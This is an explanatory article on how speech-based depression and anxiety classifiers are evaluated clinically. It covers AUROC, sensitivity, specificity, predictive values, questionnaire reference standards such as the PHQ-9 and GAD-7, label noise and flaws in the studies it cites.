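# How speech-based depression and anxiety classifiers are evaluated clinically: AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and the limits of reported scores

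## What speech classifiers produce and how a screening test is scored

A speech-based depression or anxiety classifier is a program that takes a recording or transcript of someone talking and returns a number meant to estimate how likely the speaker is to have depression or an anxiety disorder. Companies and university groups have built these programs chiefly for primary care and health insurance, because depression often goes unnoticed there. Clinicians identify only about half of patients with major depression, according to the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) screening guidance, *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023). Evaluating a classifier clinically means comparing its numbers with a trusted measure of the speaker's condition, called the reference standard, and then finding out whether patients benefit when a clinic acts on the numbers.

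### What goes in

Recordings differ mainly in how much the researchers control what the speaker talks about. If everyone reads the same passage aloud, only the voice can vary. More often, people answer a set question. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) tested a product of the Californian company Kintsugi on adults who had answered "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026) describes a later Kintsugi model, for which people talked into their own phones and laptops about a favourite holiday, sport or actor, topics with no direct link to mental health. *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue* (Riad, 2024) asked 865 French adults how they were feeling and how they had been sleeping, which is close to asking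 them part of a depression questionnaire aloud.

Other groups use conversations that would have taken place anyway. In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) used a model from Ellipsis Health to analyse 2,007 calls between members of the American insurer Highmark and their case managers. The case managers had gone through a depression questionnaire during the calls, so annotators covered those parts with white noise in the audio and cut them from the transcripts to keep the model from using the answers. In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of 1,108 ordinary primary care visits, few of which were for depression.

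### Voice and words

Early systems used acoustic features that engineers picked by hand. *DepFlow* (2026), a paper on synthetic speech for depression detection, lists the usual ones: pitch, energy, speech rate, the spread of sound over frequencies, and jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in timing and loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. The clinical idea is that people in a depressive episode tend to speak more slowly, hesitate more and pause for longer.

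Most recent systems replace the list of speech features with the internal representation of a large neural network, such as wav2vec 2.0 or the transcription model Whisper, that has already learned a general task from large amounts of speech. For the small version of Whisper, this representation is a string of 768 numbers, none of which obviously corresponds to pitch or pausing. A smaller model is trained to convert these numbers into a depression score. Riad trained only this smaller model and left the large networks unchanged, while Abramenko and colleagues also adapted Whisper.

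Word-based systems need a transcript. The simplest that Chen and colleagues tried counts how many words fall into dictionary categories, such as sadness, family or personal pronouns, and weights the counts. Visits with depressed patients had more pronouns, more sad words and a less positive tone. The best performer was a general language model, GPT-OSS, which received no training examples at all. Its prompt cast it as an experienced psychiatrist and told it to output a probability of high depression risk. It reached an AUROC of 0.774. (AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, ties counting half; guessing gives 0.5.)

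GPT-OSS did about as well using only the clinic staff's side of the conversation (0.743) as using only the patient's (0.736). Chen and colleagues suggest that clinicians mirror the language of depressed patients. A simpler explanation is that some of the doctors already knew about the depression and were talking about it, in which case the model was partly detecting an existing diagnosis.

Many systems combine both sources. Karlin and colleagues ran one model on the member's voice and another on the transcript, then took a weighted sum of the two scores.

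A classifier that receives only audio can still use the speaker's words, because the recording contains them. Abramenko and colleagues describe their model as working exclusively on acoustic properties, yet they trained one of its components to reproduce, from sound, what a text model computes from the transcript. They also cloned the voices in 590 test recordings and had every clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*, so that depressed and non-depressed speakers said identical words. AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and a passage from *1984* gave 0.67. The voice therefore carries some information about depression, but a good part of the original performance probably came from the words. Both conclusions are approximate, because the model had never been given synthetic speech, which may account for some of the drop, and a cloned voice still sounds male or female, young or old, which is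 a weak clue to depression.

### From score to flag

A speech classifier produces a continuous score. Abramenko and colleagues trained theirs so that higher scores go with higher questionnaire totals, and the score has no other meaning. The Highmark model predicts the questionnaire total itself, and its predictions were off by about 4 points on average on a 24-point scale. Mazur and colleagues scaled their score from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.7 can be read as a 70% chance of depression only if someone has checked the calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

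To act on a score, a clinic needs a threshold above which the program flags a person. Mazur and colleagues set two. Scores above 0.5631 produced the message "Signs of Depression Detected", scores below 0.4449 produced "Signs of Depression Not Detected", and scores in between were indeterminate, with a recommendation for further evaluation. A lower threshold catches more depressed people but also flags more healthy ones, so where to set it depends on how bad it is to miss a case compared with sending a healthy person for an interview.

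Classifiers that cover anxiety return a second score, which may add little. In the test data of Abramenko and colleagues, people's scores on depression and anxiety questionnaires correlated at 0.85, as expected for two conditions that often occur together, but the model's two scores correlated at 0.999. For practical purposes the two model scores are the same, so the anxiety results are poor evidence that speech carries a signal specific to anxiety.

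### The questionnaires behind the labels

In nearly all of this work, a "case" is a person whose questionnaire total reaches a cut-off. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, turned the nine diagnostic criteria for depression into nine questions about the past two weeks. The patient scores each from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. Mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10 (the usual cut-off), moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question on suicidal thoughts, so its totals run from 0 to 24, but it keeps the cut-off of 10. Karlin and colleagues used it because nobody can follow up a worrying answer in an archived call.

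For anxiety, *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) introduced a similar questionnaire, the GAD-7. It has seven questions about symptoms such as uncontrollable worry, restlessness and irritability, and total scores range from 0 to 21. Anxiety counts as mild from 5, moderate from 10 and severe from 15, and the usual cut-off is again 10.

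A cut-off can put people with nearly identical scores into different groups. With a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10, someone who answers "several days" to all nine questions scores 9 and is a non-case, but changing one answer to "more than half the days" makes the same person a case. Being a case also doesn't establish that someone has the disorder. In *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009), a telephone survey of nearly 200,000 Americans, only about half of those scoring 10 or more met the questionnaire's own rule for major depressive disorder. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict the questionnaire result, which may differ from a diagnosis. The description of *R-GCRED*, a framework for predicting depression from a public set of research interviews called DAIC-WOZ, rightly includes a warning that its severity output estimates a PHQ-8 score and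 is not an independent clinical diagnosis.

### Screening, diagnosis and monitoring

Screening means testing people who have no diagnosis and show no recognised signs of the disorder. The USPSTF recommends screening all adults for depression, and *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2026), a summary in *American Family Physician*, repeats this advice. USPSTF's *Anxiety Disorders in Adults* (2023) recommends anxiety screening for adults up to the age of 64. A positive result for either disorder is a reason for further assessment but is not enough for a diagnosis.

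A diagnosis requires a clinical assessment. For the PHQ-9, Kroenke and colleagues expect the clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania before deciding that a high-scoring patient has a depressive disorder. A recording of someone describing a favourite holiday can't rule these out.

Monitoring tracks the course of a known condition. In *Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression*, for example, Hartnagel, Emden and colleagues (2024) predicted severity from the speech of patients undergoing sleep deprivation therapy. A score that works for screening, by separating depressed people from healthy ones, can still be useless for telling whether one patient is better this week than last.

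Developers mostly intend these classifiers for screening, with a clinician making the decision. Mazur and colleagues present the Kintsugi tool as an aid for primary care doctors and say it should not be used alone as a screening or diagnostic test. Chen and colleagues imagine an alert during the visit, based on audio that note-taking software already records. GPT-OSS reached an AUROC of 0.675 from roughly the patient's first hundred words. The Highmark calls fit the definition of screening less well because the main analysis used conversations with behavioural health case managers, so many of the members had presumably already come to someone's attention.

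### One table for 1,000 people

Suppose that 1,000 people give a recording, and that 200 of them have depression according to the reference standard. The numbers here are invented.

| | Depression | No depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 200 | 360 |
| Cleared | 40 | 600 | 640 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of the tested population with the condition, is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns. Sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag, is 600 out of 800, or 75%.

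The rows of the table show how likely a patient's result is to be correct. Of the 360 people flagged, 160 have depression, so the positive predictive value, the probability that a flagged person has the condition, is 44%. Of the 640 people cleared, 600 do not have depression, so the negative predictive value is 94%. The test catches four in five cases but is wrong about most of the people it flags, because people without depression outnumber those with it four to one. Both predictive values would change with prevalence, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

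Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is a poor guide here. It is 76% in the table, but a program that labelled everyone negative would score 80%.

Sensitivity or specificity reported alone is of very little use, because moving the cut-off raises one and lowers the other. This is true of questionnaires as well as speech scores. When Spitzer and colleagues compared the GAD-7 with clinical interviews, raising the cut-off from 8 to 15 raised specificity from 76% to 95% and lowered sensitivity from 92% to 48%.

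### Training, validation and test sets

A neural network can fit the people it was trained on almost perfectly and still perform poorly on other people. Researchers therefore divide their data into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, then use the validation set to decide which network to use, when to stop training and where to put the threshold. They measure the result on the test set, and the measurement is unbiased only if nobody has used that set to choose anything.

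Abramenko and colleagues had 23,743 people for training, 6,047 for validation and 5,353 for testing, with no person in more than one set. They correctly stopped each training run where the validation result peaked and only then computed the test result. But they chose the best "teacher", a model whose scores a later model learned to imitate, by its performance on the test set. This leaked information from the test set into model selection, though with so many test speakers it probably inflated the results only slightly.

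Karlin and colleagues designed their study to rule out that kind of slip. Ellipsis Health did not see the questionnaire scores for the 671 test calls until it had submitted its predictions. AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.83, depending on the PHQ-8 cut-off, both on these calls and on the 1,336 calls the company had used for refinement. Riad also kept a separate test set, but it included only 131 people, so chance could have a large effect on the results.

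The term "validation" can mislead, since clinical papers often use it for the final test. Mazur and colleagues report a training set of 10,442 people and a "validation" set of 4,456, and take their sensitivity and specificity from the second. With only two sets for training, tuning and testing, they either tuned the model within the training set or used the second set for both tuning and testing.

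When data are scarce, researchers may use cross-validation instead. Chen and colleagues split their visits into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. GPT-OSS needed no training, so they ran it on all 1,108 visits and chose its threshold using those same visits. This probably makes its reported sensitivity of 74% somewhat too high, but it doesn't affect the AUROC, which involves no threshold.

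### What an evaluation has to answer

A published figure depends on the answers to five questions, and a weak answer to an early one undermines the later ones. Is the label right, so that people above the questionnaire's cut-off really have the disorder? Does the score rank people, with cases tending to score higher than non-cases? Does the threshold suit the clinic that will use it? Is the test set free of speakers and giveaways that also appear in the training data? Does the result hold for new people, recruited elsewhere and recorded on other equipment?

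Good answers to the other questions do not show that using the classifier helps patients. The USPSTF found two randomised trials of anxiety screening in primary care, with 918 participants in total. The groups did not differ in anxiety or depressive symptoms 13 to 22 weeks later in either trial.

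## The questionnaires and interviews used as the standard of truth

Developers use questionnaires as labels mostly because people can fill in a PHQ-9 by themselves in a few minutes, while a diagnostic interview takes a trained person's time for every participant. Neither Abramenko and colleagues nor Karlin and colleagues used diagnostic interviews, so a good result in their studies shows agreement with a questionnaire. How much it shows about depression depends on how often the questionnaire is wrong, and on whether the classifier is wrong about the same people.

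### Diagnostic interviews

To measure a questionnaire's errors, researchers give it to a group of people and have someone who hasn't seen the answers interview the same people. Careful studies usually use the SCID-5, an interview in which a trained clinician applies the criteria of DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual.

The SCID-5 is a semi-structured interview. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018, abstract for the symposium *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*) liken this type to a guided diagnostic conversation in which the interviewer asks standard questions, can add others, and uses clinical judgement to decide whether a symptom is present. If a patient reports sleeping badly, the clinician can ask whether a new baby is keeping her awake, whereas her PHQ-9 score would be the same either way. In a fully structured interview,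 someone without clinical training reads out a script without adding questions, which may make the results more consistent but less valid. The MINI, a short fully structured interview, is designed to be overinclusive.

Even the SCID-5 depends on what patients are willing to disclose, so it is only the best available approximation to the truth.

### How often the questionnaires are wrong

In the original validation of the PHQ-9, a psychologist or psychiatric social worker telephoned 580 primary care patients within 48 hours after they completed the form. At the cut-off of 10, sensitivity and specificity for major depression were both 88%. Only 41 of the patients had major depression, so the sensitivity is based on the form detecting 36 of 41 people, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from those counts runs from about 74% to 95%. Of the 103 patients who reached the cut-off, roughly a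 third had major depression, a third had a depressive disorder with fewer symptoms, and a third had no depressive disorder.

Much better evidence now comes from *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021), which pooled the individual records of 44,503 people from 100 studies. It excluded people recruited from psychiatric settings or because of known depressive symptoms, since they would not need screening. In the 47 studies that used a semi-structured interview, nearly always a version of the SCID, sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off of 10 were both 85%. Specificity was 89% among people known not to already have a mental health diagnosis or treatment.

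The PHQ-9 did worse against other interviews. Its sensitivity was 74% against the MINI and 64% against other fully structured interviews, although the questionnaire and cut-off were the same. Negeri and colleagues attribute this to these scripted interviews diagnosing many people who don't have major depression. For these people, a correct negative PHQ-9 result is then counted as a missed case. Errors in the reference standard can be counted against a speech classifier in the same way.

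The scores of people with and without major depression also overlap a good deal. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* analysed the same 44,503 people and found a mean total of 13 in those with major depression and 4 in those without, but about a quarter of the depressed people scored 9 or less. The cut-off that looked best varied from 3 to 18 between studies, mainly because the typical study had only 28 cases.

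The GAD-7 misses more cases than its first results suggested. For the original validation, Spitzer and colleagues arranged telephone interviews with 965 of their 2,740 primary care patients. They found 89% sensitivity and 82% specificity for generalised anxiety disorder at the cut-off of 10, and Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *GAD-7 anxiety scale* (2021), a scoring sheet for clinicians, still gives these figures. *Generalized anxiety disorder 7-item (GAD-7) and 2-item (GAD-2) scales* (Aktürk, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2025), a Cochrane review of 48 studies, found a sensitivity of only 64%, with 91% specificity. For anxiety disorders of any kind, sensitivity was 48%, so the questionnaire missed about half of the people who had one.

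One likely reason for the drop is that Spitzer and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same patients on whom they measured its accuracy, which tends to overstate accuracy. The mix of patients is a less likely explanation, because sensitivity tended to be higher in the two thirds of the review's studies that recruited people with a particular condition, such as epilepsy or cancer.

The review is weaker evidence than the PHQ-9 analysis. It combined published results instead of individual records, so where a study had not reported results at the cut-off of 10, the reviewers used the nearest cut-off available. They rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias. In the review's summary, *How accurate are GAD-7 and GAD-2 questionnaires for detecting anxiety disorders?* (Aktürk, Fomenko and colleagues, 2025), they call their estimates "rough averages".

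| Questionnaire (cut-off 10) | Condition | Evidence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Major depression | Original validation | 88% | 88% |
| PHQ-9 | Major depression | Negeri and colleagues, semi-structured interviews | 85% | 85% |
| PHQ-9 | Major depression | Negeri and colleagues, MINI | 74% | 89% |
| PHQ-9 | Major depression | Negeri and colleagues, other fully structured interviews | 64% | 88% |
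| GAD-7 | Generalised anxiety disorder | Original validation | 89% | 82% |
| GAD-7 | Generalised anxiety disorder | Aktürk and colleagues | 64% | 91% |
| GAD-7 | Any anxiety disorder | Aktürk and colleagues | 48% | 91% |

### A perfect test with imperfect labels

Suppose a speech test flags everyone with depression and nobody else, but the researchers testing it have only PHQ-9 labels. The figures that follow are calculations, not study results, and assume the PHQ-9 has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity however common depression is.

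If 100 of 1,000 people have depression, the questionnaire labels 85 of them as cases. It also labels 135 of the 900 healthy people as cases, for a total of 220. A perfect test flags only 85 of these 220, so its measured sensitivity is 39%. Its measured specificity is 98%, because it clears 765 of the 780 people the questionnaire clears.

If 300 people out of 1,000 have depression, the questionnaire correctly identifies 255 of them and wrongly flags 105 people without depression. The test's measured sensitivity is now 255 out of 360, or 71%, and its measured specificity is 93%. Only the prevalence has changed, since the test is still perfect and the questionnaire is no better than before. The AUROC, which for a yes/no test is the average of sensitivity and specificity, would be 0.68 in the earlier example and 0.82 in this one.

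Anxiety labels are no better. A perfect test scored against them would have a measured sensitivity of 49%, based on the review's figures for generalised anxiety disorder and a prevalence of 12%, the median in the studies it pooled.

A real speech test also makes mistakes, so the calculation must assume that they are independent of the questionnaire's mistakes. Among people with depression, and likewise among people without it, the speech test must be no more likely to misclassify those whom the questionnaire misclassifies. Under this assumption, at 30% prevalence, a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% would have a measured sensitivity of 63% and a measured specificity of 76%.

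If the speech test and the questionnaire misclassify some of the same people, the test's measured accuracy can be too high instead of too low. In the extreme case, the speech test makes every mistake that the questionnaire makes, plus a few more. Its measured sensitivity and specificity would then be 96% and 95%, though the true figures are still both 80%.

| Speech test | Prevalence | True sensitivity / specificity | Measured against the questionnaire |
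|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 100% / 100% | 39% / 98% |
| Perfect | 30% | 100% / 100% | 71% / 93% |
| Imperfect, independent errors | 30% | 80% / 80% | 63% / 76% |
| Imperfect, maximum overlap of errors | 30% | 80% / 80% | 96% / 95% |

Real classifiers presumably fall somewhere between the last two rows, since some of their errors are likely to overlap with the questionnaire's. A person with a chronic illness may score PHQ-9 points for tiredness, poor sleep and poor appetite without being depressed, and may also sound tired. Someone who plays down low mood on a form may also play it down on the phone. Training on questionnaire totals increases the overlap, because the model is also fitted to any questionnaire errors that leave a trace in the voice.

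Age and sex could leave such a trace. Negeri and colleagues found that the specificity of the PHQ-9 was typically about 5 percentage points higher in people aged 60 or over than in younger people, and about 3 points higher in men than in women. So among people without depression, the PHQ-9 is most likely to mislabel younger women as cases. Younger women can usually be recognised by their voices, so a model that gave them slightly higher scores would agree better with the labels without being any better at detecting depression.

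Abramenko and colleagues expected errors in their labels because the questions are personal and subjective. To keep the model from fitting those errors, they trained it to give similar scores to two clips of the same person recorded a few minutes apart. At the threshold where sensitivity and specificity are equal, this raised both from 67.5% to 69.7% on the depression task. The method helps against random noise, but it can't remove an error that affects both the questionnaire answers and the voice, because that error is present in both clips and in the test labels.

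If a speech model's errors are independent of the errors in its questionnaire labels, the noise in those labels makes the model look less accurate than it is. Questionnaire labels alone can't show whether the errors are independent.

### Listening again to 42 calls

Karlin and colleagues selected 42 calls in which the model's predicted PHQ-8 total and the actual total were at least two severity categories apart, for example "none" and "moderate". Five licensed therapists, who knew neither total, listened to the calls without the questionnaire portion and rated each member's depression as none, mild, moderate or severe. Their ratings were consistent with the model twice as often as with the questionnaire. Karlin and colleagues take this as a sign that speech analysis may be less prone to bias than self-report.

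The exercise can still be used to compare the model with the questionnaire, even though therapists heard only the calls on which the two disagreed, because calls on which they agreed can't help show which is better. But it doesn't measure how accurate either one is, because therapists didn't hear the calls where both made the same mistake, such as rating a severely depressed member as healthy.

The scoring rule is a bigger problem. A therapist's rating counted as agreement if it was in the same category or an adjacent one. Suppose a member's PHQ-8 total means "none" and the model predicts "moderate". A rating of "mild", "moderate" or "severe" agrees with the model, while only "none" or "mild" agrees with the questionnaire. A therapist who chose ratings at random would therefore agree with the model one and a half times as often as with the questionnaire. The same happens if the questionnaire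 indicates "severe" and the model predicts "mild". The rule favours whichever of the two is closer to the middle of the scale, which was probably the model in most cases, since Karlin and colleagues report that it underrated severely depressed members. With only 42 calls, a ratio of two to one is hard to distinguish from one and a half to one.

The therapists also had much the same evidence as the model. If someone chatted cheerfully and then admitted to severe symptoms when asked, the therapists would have thought the person was exaggerating, and the model would have rated the symptoms as milder than reported. If so, their agreement reflects a shared error, and the questionnaire was right.

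The number of calls is also puzzling. The paper gives 42 once as a share of all 2,007 calls and once as a share of the 1,336 development calls, and it seems low either way. The average error is about 4 points and the categories are 5 points wide, so by a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed errors, about one call in ten should have a gap of two categories. The 42 calls may have met another condition that the paper doesn't mention.

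The exercise makes it plausible that some of the model's worst apparent errors were errors in the questionnaire. Finding out how many would require SCID-5 interviews with a random sample of members, including those for whom the model and the questionnaire gave the same result.

### Depression and anxiety as separate targets

A classifier that reports depression and anxiety separately needs separate evidence for each, which is hard to get from questionnaires because their totals are so closely related. In the original validation of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, patients' totals correlated at 0.84 with their totals when an interviewer asked the same questions within two days. In the test data of Abramenko and colleagues, PHQ-9 totals correlated about as strongly, at 0.846, with totals on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire. The comparison is loose because the two groups of people were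 different, but a person's PHQ-9 total seems to be about as closely related to their GAD-7 total as to a second PHQ-9 total.

Still, many people's depression and anxiety totals diverge. The correlation of 0.846 between the questionnaire totals means that about 28% of the variation in one is unrelated to the other, compared with 0.2% for the model's depression and anxiety scores, which correlate at 0.999. Abramenko and colleagues also report a rank correlation, which implies that the two questionnaires put about 85% of pairs of people in the same order, ignoring ties. The model's two scores do so for 98.5%. The model therefore offers almost no way to tell an anxious person who isn't depressed from a depressed person who isn't anxious.

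Abramenko and colleagues call the reason an open question. The model's design may be part of it, since both scores come from one shared set of features and only the last few layers are separate. Thirty seconds of speech may also carry a signal of general distress and little that is specific to either condition.

The model's results for anxiety are nearly as good as those for depression, but a score that measured only depression would also do well at picking out people with high GAD-7 totals. A fairer test would include only people below the PHQ-9 cut-off and check whether the anxiety score still separates those with high GAD-7 totals from the rest.

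### A study with SCID-5 diagnoses

Some researchers have avoided the questionnaire problem by using diagnoses as labels. This is sensible in pregnancy, where the GAD-7 seems to work less well. *Diagnostic Validity of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder - 7 (GAD-7) among Pregnant Women* compared the questionnaire with a fully structured interview and found that even the best cut-off, 7, gave only 73% sensitivity and 67% specificity. Timing may explain part of the shortfall, since the interview covered the past 12 months and the GAD-7 covers two weeks.

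*Using Speech to Develop Multivariable Prediction Models for Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) used interviews with 146 pregnant participants in British Columbia, recorded between July 2019 and May 2020. According to the SCID-5, 19 had major depression and 28 had generalised anxiety disorder, including 3 who had both. The other 102 had no known current or past psychiatric disorder. The researchers trained several models on features of the sound, once with the full recording, which included the interviewer's voice, and once with only the participant's speech.

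The study's summary reports F1-scores, not AUROCs. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it depends on prevalence and can't be compared with the AUROCs of other studies.

| Audio used | Major depression, F1 | Generalised anxiety disorder, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and interviewer | 74–77% | 76–80% |
| Patient only | 42–45% | 51–65% |

Most of the performance on depression disappeared when the models used only the patient's speech. If the F1-score is for the depressed group alone, a useless program that flagged all 19 cases and 102 controls would get 27%. If it is an average over cases and controls, a program that cleared everyone would get 46%, slightly more than the models that used only the patient's speech.

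If the recordings were of the diagnostic interviews themselves, the interviewer's speech may have revealed the diagnosis. In a SCID-5 interview, the clinician asks more follow-up questions when a patient reports low mood and otherwise moves on to the next topic. A model could learn to recognise this pattern, which reflects what the clinician has already found out, and would then be no use for screening people whom nobody has interviewed.

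The validation was probably internal, because the researchers cite a software tool for stratified cross-validation, which keeps the share of cases the same in each part of the data, and report a wide spread around their averages. When they added social and pregnancy-related information to the speech features, the best anxiety model scored 78%, plus or minus 20 points. If the data were split into five parts, each test would include about four of the 19 participants with depression, so correctly identifying one more of them would raise the sensitivity by about 25 points.

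This study's SCID-5 labels were better than those in the much larger Kintsugi and Highmark studies, but its sample is too small for a firm estimate of accuracy. Because the comparison group had neither condition, good results would not show that speech can be used to distinguish depression from anxiety.

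## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

Most studies of speech classifiers report the AUROC first because it summarizes performance without requiring anyone to choose a threshold. Abramenko and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.79 for the Kintsugi model, which means that if one case and one non-case are picked at random, the model has a 79% chance of scoring the case higher. It does not mean that 79% of people get a correct result. Clinics don't see patients in such pairs, so an AUROC needs further interpretation before it can be applied to patients.

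### Two ways to calculate it

Suppose a classifier gives three people with depression scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four people without it scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One way to calculate the AUROC is to start with a threshold so high that the classifier flags nobody, then lower it past one score at a time.

| Lowest score flagged | Cases flagged (sensitivity) | Non-cases flagged (1 − specificity) |
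|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the middle column on the vertical axis against the right-hand column on the horizontal axis. Here it rises by 1/3 for each case and moves right by 1/4 for each non-case. The area under it consists of four rectangles, each 1/4 wide, with heights of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, and their areas add up to 0.75. Random scores would on average follow the diagonal, giving an area of 0.5.

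The other way needs no thresholds. Three cases and four non-cases make 12 pairs. The case with 0.8 outscores all four non-cases, the case with 0.6 outscores three, and the case with 0.4 outscores two. The classifier therefore ranks 9 of the 12 pairs correctly, which again gives 0.75.

The answers match because the height of each column is the share of cases that outscore one non-case. When the threshold reaches the non-case at 0.5, for example, the classifier has already flagged the two of the three cases that have higher scores. Adding up the columns is therefore the same as counting the pairs.

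*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains this equivalence to radiologists, for whom ties matter. In its example, one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each of the 51 abnormal scans with each of the 58 normal ones gives 2,958 pairs, and in 310 of these both scans got the same rating. Counting each tie as half a correct ranking gives an AUROC of 0.893. Speech classifiers usually produce finely graded scores, so ties are rare.

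### What a ranking can't show

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the classifier in the example halved all its scores, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but a clinic using a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag anyone. For the same reason, a high AUROC does not show that a model is well calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates the probability of ovarian cancer. Dividing its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the new probabilities would be too low to justify advanced surgery, even for women at extremely high risk.

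Prevalence doesn't affect AUROC either. If each non-case in the example became ten people with the same score, the classifier would rank 90 of 120 pairs correctly, which is still 0.75. But if the clinic flags everyone who scores 0.6 or more, the share of flagged people who have depression would fall from two in three to two in twelve.

AUROC also takes no account of which errors do more harm. Consider two programs that rank the same seven people in different orders:

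| | Order of scores, highest first | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | case, case, non-case, non-case, non-case, case, non-case | 0.75 |
| Program B | non-case, case, case, case, non-case, non-case, non-case | 0.75 |

Program A can find two of the three cases with no false alarms, but to find the third it must also flag three of the four healthy people. Program B can find all three cases with one false alarm. A clinic that mainly wants to avoid missing depression should choose B, unless it has only two interview slots, in which case it should choose A.

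Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. They still recommend reporting it, along with a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases and non-cases, and a measure of clinical utility that weighs false alarms against missed cases.

### Borderline people and questionnaire cut-offs

A classifier's AUROC also depends on who takes the test. Leaving out people close to the questionnaire's cut-off raises the AUROC, because they are the hardest to classify. In the seven-person example, suppose the case with a score of 0.4 has a PHQ-9 total of 10 and the non-case with a score of 0.7 has a total of 9. Without these two people, the classifier ranks every remaining pair correctly and its AUROC is 1.

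The effect is smaller in a realistic population, but still considerable. If symptom severity and the classifier's score are jointly normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and the most severely affected 30% of people count as cases, a rough calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.74. If researchers exclude the third of cases closest to the cut-off and the 20% of the population just below it, the AUROC rises to about 0.80. Comparing psychiatric patients with healthy volunteers has a similar effect, because few people in such a study are borderline.

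Moving the cut-off that defines a case also changes the AUROC. In the same imaginary population, with nobody excluded, counting only the most severe 10% as cases gives an AUROC of about 0.77 instead of 0.74. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes a model that estimates PHQ-9 totals from conversations with an AI system. Its AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 across all the PHQ-9 cut-offs from 3 to 24.

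This makes averages over several cut-offs hard to interpret. Abramenko and colleagues report a depression AUROC of 0.79, which is the mean of the AUROCs at PHQ-9 cut-offs of 10 and 15. Their anxiety AUROC of 0.78 is the mean of those at GAD-7 cut-offs of 5, 10 and 15. They had a sensible reason to average, since they wanted one model that works at several levels of severity. But they report only the averages, so readers cannot compare them directly with another study's AUROC at the usual cut-off of 10. Even their own depression and anxiety figures are not quite comparable, because only the anxiety average includes a cut-off for mild symptoms. Karlin and colleagues give a range across cut-offs, which is more informative.

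### Precision-recall area

When cases are rare, some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The curve shows how the positive predictive value changes as a lower threshold catches more of the cases.

A common way to calculate the AUPRC is to go down the ranking, record at each case the share of people so far who are cases, and average these shares. In the original seven-person example, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, which average 0.76. With ten times as many non-cases, the average drops to 0.43, although the AUROC stays at 0.75. The AUPRC expected from guessing equals the prevalence, so it also drops, from 0.43 to 0.07. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence, and comparing AUPRCs between studies with different prevalences is a mistake.

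*Evidence-Bounded Mental Health Reasoning from Heterogeneous Speech Protocols* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes EviBound, a system designed to combine several kinds of speech data and block any statement in its written reports that the available data can't support. In a test for anxiety on 264 people, 35 of whom were cases, EviBound reached an AUROC of 0.88.

If the scores of cases and non-cases follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.88 corresponds to a specificity of about 80% at a sensitivity of 80%. The system would then flag 28 of the 35 cases and about 46 of the 229 non-cases, so only 38% of the people it flagged would have anxiety. With a stricter threshold that caught half the cases, about 62% of those flagged would have anxiety. These percentages are calculated from the assumption above, not reported in the paper. A precision-recall curve shows this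 kind of information, which an AUROC leaves out.

Gao and colleagues calculated the AUPRC for anxiety but don't report it, and they warn that its intervals are less stable because there were so few cases. AUPRC generally has this weakness because it depends heavily on the people ranked highest, who are only a handful when there are 35 cases. The anxiety result is also narrower than the paper's subject suggests, since 256 of the 264 people came from one Chinese collection of interviews, which supplied transcripts and precomputed features but no raw audio.

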